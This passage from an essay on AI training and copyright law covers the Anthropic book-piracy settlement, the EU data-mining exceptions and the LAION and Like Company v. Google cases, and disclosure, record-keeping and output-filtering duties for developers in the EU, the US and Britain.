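| Training | Tell an owner whether her work was used | A bill in the US Congress |
| Output | Prevent near-copies | A Munich ruling on nine songs; a voluntary EU code |

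### What Anthropic paid for its pirated library

Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* left Anthropic facing a trial over the books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The company settled for $1.5 billion instead. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is four times the $750 that courts most often award and a fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic must also destroy its pirated copies of those works. In return, the owners give up their claims over copying before 25 August 2025, but they keep any claims about what Claude produces and about anything Anthropic does later, and they grant no licence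 for future use of the books.

A book qualified for the Anthropic settlement only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its copyright owner had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, so even allowing for duplicates, the settlement probably leaves out most of the books. Several Italian publishers asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to widen the list. She refused, pointing out that owners of unlisted books can still sue. They can, but under American law, owners who did not register in time generally cannot get the fixed damages that made this case so expensive.

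Authors often receive only half of the settlement payment. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reports an estimated $3,127 per claimed work after costs. Authors and publishers usually split this equally if the publishing contract is still in force. An author's half, about $1,560, is less than the $2,500 that HarperCollins offered its authors for a three-year training licence.

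The settlement also provides some evidence of how hard it is to find owners. The administrator's notices reached potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the listed works, and owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or roughly $31 per work, on the search and on handling claims. So a developer that wants to license books can afford to find most of the owners. But the administrator had registration records, book numbers and the help of more than 170 publishers, so these results are weak evidence of how hard it is to find the owners of pictures.

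Besides money, some authors asked for licensing schemes, credit in Claude's answers, or the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín said these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had also said that it did not train any commercially released model on the two pirate collections in the case, which would have made deletion harder to justify.

A settlement sets no precedent, so it does not oblige other developers to buy their books. Judge Stein could still accept OpenAI's argument that downloading from a pirate library is part of a single transformative use. But Anthropic's settlement came to $3,000 per book, far more than the books would have cost in a shop, and a developer that buys its books and keeps the receipts avoids that risk. Given Alsup's objection to storing "everything forever", a developer could also delete works it has decided not to use.

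The authors may have to wait for their money. Writer Beware lists three appeals filed in August, two from law firms that want a share of the fees and one from an author who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

### Europe's exceptions for data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, and neither depends on whether training is transformative. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

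Article 3 allows research organisations, such as universities, and institutions such as museums and libraries to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners cannot opt out of this copying. These bodies may also keep the copies, for example to check their results later.

Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers. It also requires lawful access, but developers may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and copyright owners can opt out. For works published online, owners must opt out in a suitable way, such as through a machine-readable notice. Anthropic's permanent library would have failed both the access and retention requirements, because the company took the books from pirates and meant to keep them whether or not it trained on them.

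Under these rules, Koons's affidavit and Ross's advertisements would not matter. A developer does not have to explain why it needed a particular photograph, as long as it obtained it lawfully and the owner had not opted out. The rules are therefore more predictable than fair use, although the directive does not settle what counts as a machine-readable notice.

### One photograph in a dataset of billions

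The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested both exceptions in Hamburg. LAION, a German non-profit, had built a free dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures, each with a caption. LAION's software downloaded each picture to check that the caption matched it. One was Kneschke's, which it downloaded from the website of a stock agency whose terms of use prohibited automated copying.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled against Kneschke in September 2024. It held that building a free dataset for researchers counted as scientific research, so the agency's prohibition made no difference. It also suggested, without deciding, that a notice in ordinary language might be machine-readable.

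In December 2025 he lost again in the city's higher court, which held that the general exception also covered LAION's copy. The judges were not persuaded that software in 2021, when LAION made the copy, could reliably interpret a prohibition written in ordinary English. They allowed a further appeal.

The judges in the LAION case did not have to decide whether training a model is mining, because LAION copied the photograph to check a caption and did not train a model on it. A company can train on a dataset built by a non-profit group, as Stability AI did with LAION's. If the group relies on the research exception, copyright owners cannot stop it from building the dataset. They can opt out only when the company makes its own copies under Article 4, so the company has to check for opt-outs itself rather than assume the group did.

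Under the later Hamburg ruling, the effect of a notice also depends on what software could understand when the copying took place. Software in 2021 may have been unable to understand "no automated copying", but a current language model can. As models get better at reading, developers will find it harder to argue that their software could not read the terms of use.

### An opinion about dolphins

The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, says that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles, and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024.

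The main example in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to Rijo, when a user asked for a summary, Gemini's response included a special pool 25 metres long and criticism of the plan, neither of which appeared in the article.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also said that Like Company relies on a right for press publishers that covers only the online use of their publications, and that training is not an online use.

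*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Szpunar also thinks that the EU's three-step test does not change this. Migliore, however, expects the same test to restrict commercial AI services' use of the pastiche exception. Szpunar warns that some of his views are provisional because the questions are hypothetical. His advice is compatible with the Munich ruling on GEMA's lyrics only if memorised songs are an exception to his general rule.

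Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a German summary of the opinion, describes two conditions that Szpunar attaches to training:

- Lawful access: the developer may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers.
- Respect for opt-outs: an owner can opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to leave alone. A sentence in the terms of use may also be enough if current programs can reliably understand it.

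Owners will struggle to check whether a developer has met these two conditions. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar responds that large developers have to publish summaries of their training data.

He focused mainly on the answers that Gemini writes after fetching a web page. In his view, such an answer can infringe the publisher's right if Google reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It can also infringe if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original, though anyone remains free to repeat the facts.

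The second situation combines two questions from the art and sampling cases, whether someone can recognise the source and whether the new work replaces it. According to Rijo, Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets this test. That seems right, since readers can hardly recognise an article's expression in details that Gemini made up.

Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly allow chatbots to use them. Szpunar rejected this. He would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if its business model inherently involves the infringing use, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent that use. This standard is stricter than Midjourney's position in Los Angeles, where it blames its users.

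The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations. It may also overestimate what a publisher can achieve by refusing. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion relies on 34 assumptions about the market and gives no source for 18 of them. The most important assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. A small news site that depends on visitors from Google's search results may not dare to block Google.

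### What developers must publish

To meet their copyright duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect opt-outs, and must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

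Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers list their main datasets and, for text and pictures collected from the web, the most heavily used websites. Large developers must list the top 10 per cent of websites, measured by the amount of content collected. A newspaper will be able to see whether a developer relied on its site, but an illustrator with a small website will not learn from the list whether the developer copied her drawings. A developer can also comply with the Act and still infringe copyright, because publishing a summary does not make the copying lawful.

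California has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative systems offered to Californians must describe the sources of their training data and say whether it includes copyrighted works and whether they bought or licensed it. The law covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It allows a general description and sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

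That argument has some force against disclosing a full list of sources, which could show a competitor how to assemble a good dataset, but much less against telling one owner whether her work was used. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes this narrower approach. An owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work could obtain a subpoena for the relevant records, and if the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

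For most creators, a right to ask like this one would be more useful than a published summary.

### Keeping a record of reasons

None of these laws requires a developer to record why it wanted a work, but American courts keep asking. The Third Circuit asked this about Ross's headnotes, and the music publishers want Judge Lee to ask it about lyrics.

A useful record for the stock photograph of a beekeeper would include when and where the developer copied the picture, whether the site had an opt-out notice that day, and whether a licence was available. It would also include the purpose, such as improving the model's pictures of insects, and the date on which the developer would delete the file. After deletion, the developer could keep a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. If the photographer later supplied her picture, the developer could compute its code and look for a match,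 although matching a resized copy would require a fingerprint that tolerates changes in size.

A developer with two billion pictures can't explain its use of each one separately. It could record one reason for each source, such as a stock agency or a collection of blogs, and add detail for the works it chose individually or repeated in training. These records would fall short of Leval's rule that a court must examine each taking separately, but they would give a judge far more than developers usually provide now.

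Records made at the time are better evidence than explanations written for a lawsuit. Koons's letters to the Italian workshop in *Rogers* were more reliable than his affidavit in *Blanch* because he did not write them for a judge. The letters badly hurt his defense, so a developer's lawyers may well advise its engineers to write as little as possible.

If only careful developers keep records of their training data, they give their opponents evidence that a careless competitor never creates. That is a good reason to make the records compulsory. A regulator could require them without publishing them, and let a court or an independent auditor see them when a copyright owner sues. Courts already arrange such access case by case, but the procedure that gives the film studios' lawyers access to Midjourney's training data came more than 15 months after the studios sued.

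### Testing what comes out

Developers also need to check what their models produce. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing nine songs, and Alsup relied on Anthropic's filters when he compared its training to Google's book search. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to reducing the risk of infringing outputs. Neither the rulings nor the code defines how much testing is enough.

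Research on memorisation suggests that developers begin by removing duplicates before training. Before release, they can give the model the openings of books, songs and articles that remain common in the data and check whether it continues them word for word. After release, a filter can compare each answer with known works. For chatbots that fetch web pages, Cornelißen suggests limiting how much text an answer may borrow and comparing the answer with the original article.

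A filter for matching text is easy to build but crude. It would catch a page of *1984* but miss a picture of Superman that matches no existing frame. It would also block some lawful uses, such as a book review that quotes a paragraph. A lyrics filter could have stopped 2 Live Crew's parody, which kept Orbison's opening line. Software can't reliably tell parody or criticism from plain copying, so a strict duty to block every match would leave users with less freedom than copyright law gives them.

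A better duty would treat long passages differently from short ones. A developer could automatically block whole songs and chapters, allow brief quotations, and give copyright owners a contact for complaints about anything the filter missed. Signatories to the EU code already agree to provide such a contact. None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, so its developer has to do more before release.

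### Britain without a preferred rule

British law has an exception for data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In March 2026 the government reported to Parliament that it had dropped its preference for a broader exception with an opt-out. It said it had no preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

This gives owners in Britain more protection in principle than owners in the EU, because a company that trains a commercial model in Britain probably needs a licence. But the protection applies only to training done in Britain, which is why Getty had to drop its claim about training. A strict rule in one country may therefore move training abroad without earning that country's photographers anything.

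Britain could require developers to license works as a condition of selling their models there, even if they trained the models elsewhere. The EU has taken a step in this direction by applying its disclosure duties to every large model on its market. But Britain is a smaller market, so some developers might not offer their models there.

### What lawsuits cannot settle

Courts have supplied most of the American rules so far, but they work so slowly that a developer has usually replaced a model several times before a court rules on its training run. Thomson Reuters waited six years for the appeals ruling against Ross, by which time Ross had long been closed. The next major hearing in *Andersen* will come more than four years after the artists sued.

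The rulings also apply to few people. Judge Chhabria's decision in *Kadrey* binds thirteen authors and Meta. The *Bartz* settlement covers far more owners, but only for the listed books and one company's past copying. Some owners who left the settlement have gone back to court. Writer Beware mentions a group of lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers, in which another judge may rule differently.

These cases depend heavily on what each side proves. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* alleged no infringing outputs, and those in *Kadrey* offered little evidence of market dilution. Like Company brought a question about training to Europe's highest court without evidence that Google had trained on its articles. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, calls that case "factually murky" and urges the judges to be cautious. The ruling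 could still shape the law for every developer in Europe.

Settlements are another problem because they end a case before an appeals court can correct the trial judge. Alsup's view that training on purchased books is fair use may be right, but no higher court will review it in *Bartz*. The record companies' settlements with Udio and Suno leave fair use undecided between the parties. Richard Prince's cases over the Instagram portraits also ended in settlements.

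One advantage of lawsuits over legislation is that judges can force companies to reveal facts. The public learned about Anthropic's seven million book downloads and its large-scale book scanning because authors sued. A legislature writing rules in 2022 would have known almost nothing about either.

### The case for waiting

That is also part of the argument against fixing general rules early. The EU adopted its mining exception in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether a rule on finding "patterns, trends and correlations" was meant to cover training generative models. Szpunar thinks it does cover this. If the judges disagree, developers who relied on the exception will have spent years training models without the permission they needed.

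The Sixth Circuit's rule against unlicensed music sampling was clear, but it covered even samples that no listener would recognise. A similarly simple rule for training could also be too broad, treating a hospital's research model the same as a commercial song generator.

The European Copyright Society worries that a hasty decision could push Europe into a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, and still not solve the problems of consent and fair pay for creators. This risk is real because large companies can afford licences and universities often can't, but it applies more to a badly designed licensing duty than to rules in general.

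In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that training may not be the best stage at which to protect creators, because copyright still applies to what a model produces. On this view, governments should keep access to data easy and enforce the law against infringing outputs. That would deal with the near-copies of Superman and *1984*, but it wouldn't help an illustrator who loses commissions to pictures that look nothing like hers, or one who doesn't want her work used. Biga does support the EU's opt-out, provided that owners have a standard machine-readable way to use it.

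Companies are starting to agree on such a standard without waiting for a law. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training. The signal does not cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, which is the main use at issue in Like Company's case. If a statute had specified one technical format in 2019, this kind of change might have been harder, so a law should probably require developers to respect any widely used signal without specifying its format.

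The argument for delaying rules is strongest for those that decide which training is lawful, because they depend on facts about memorisation and markets that researchers are still establishing. It is weaker for a duty to keep records, because judges will need to know what a developer copied, where it got the works and when it deleted them, whether the law ends up requiring permission, payment or neither. If the developer doesn't record this information at the time, recovering it later may be impossible. Anthropic catalogued its library but still could not estimate how many copies it had made in training.
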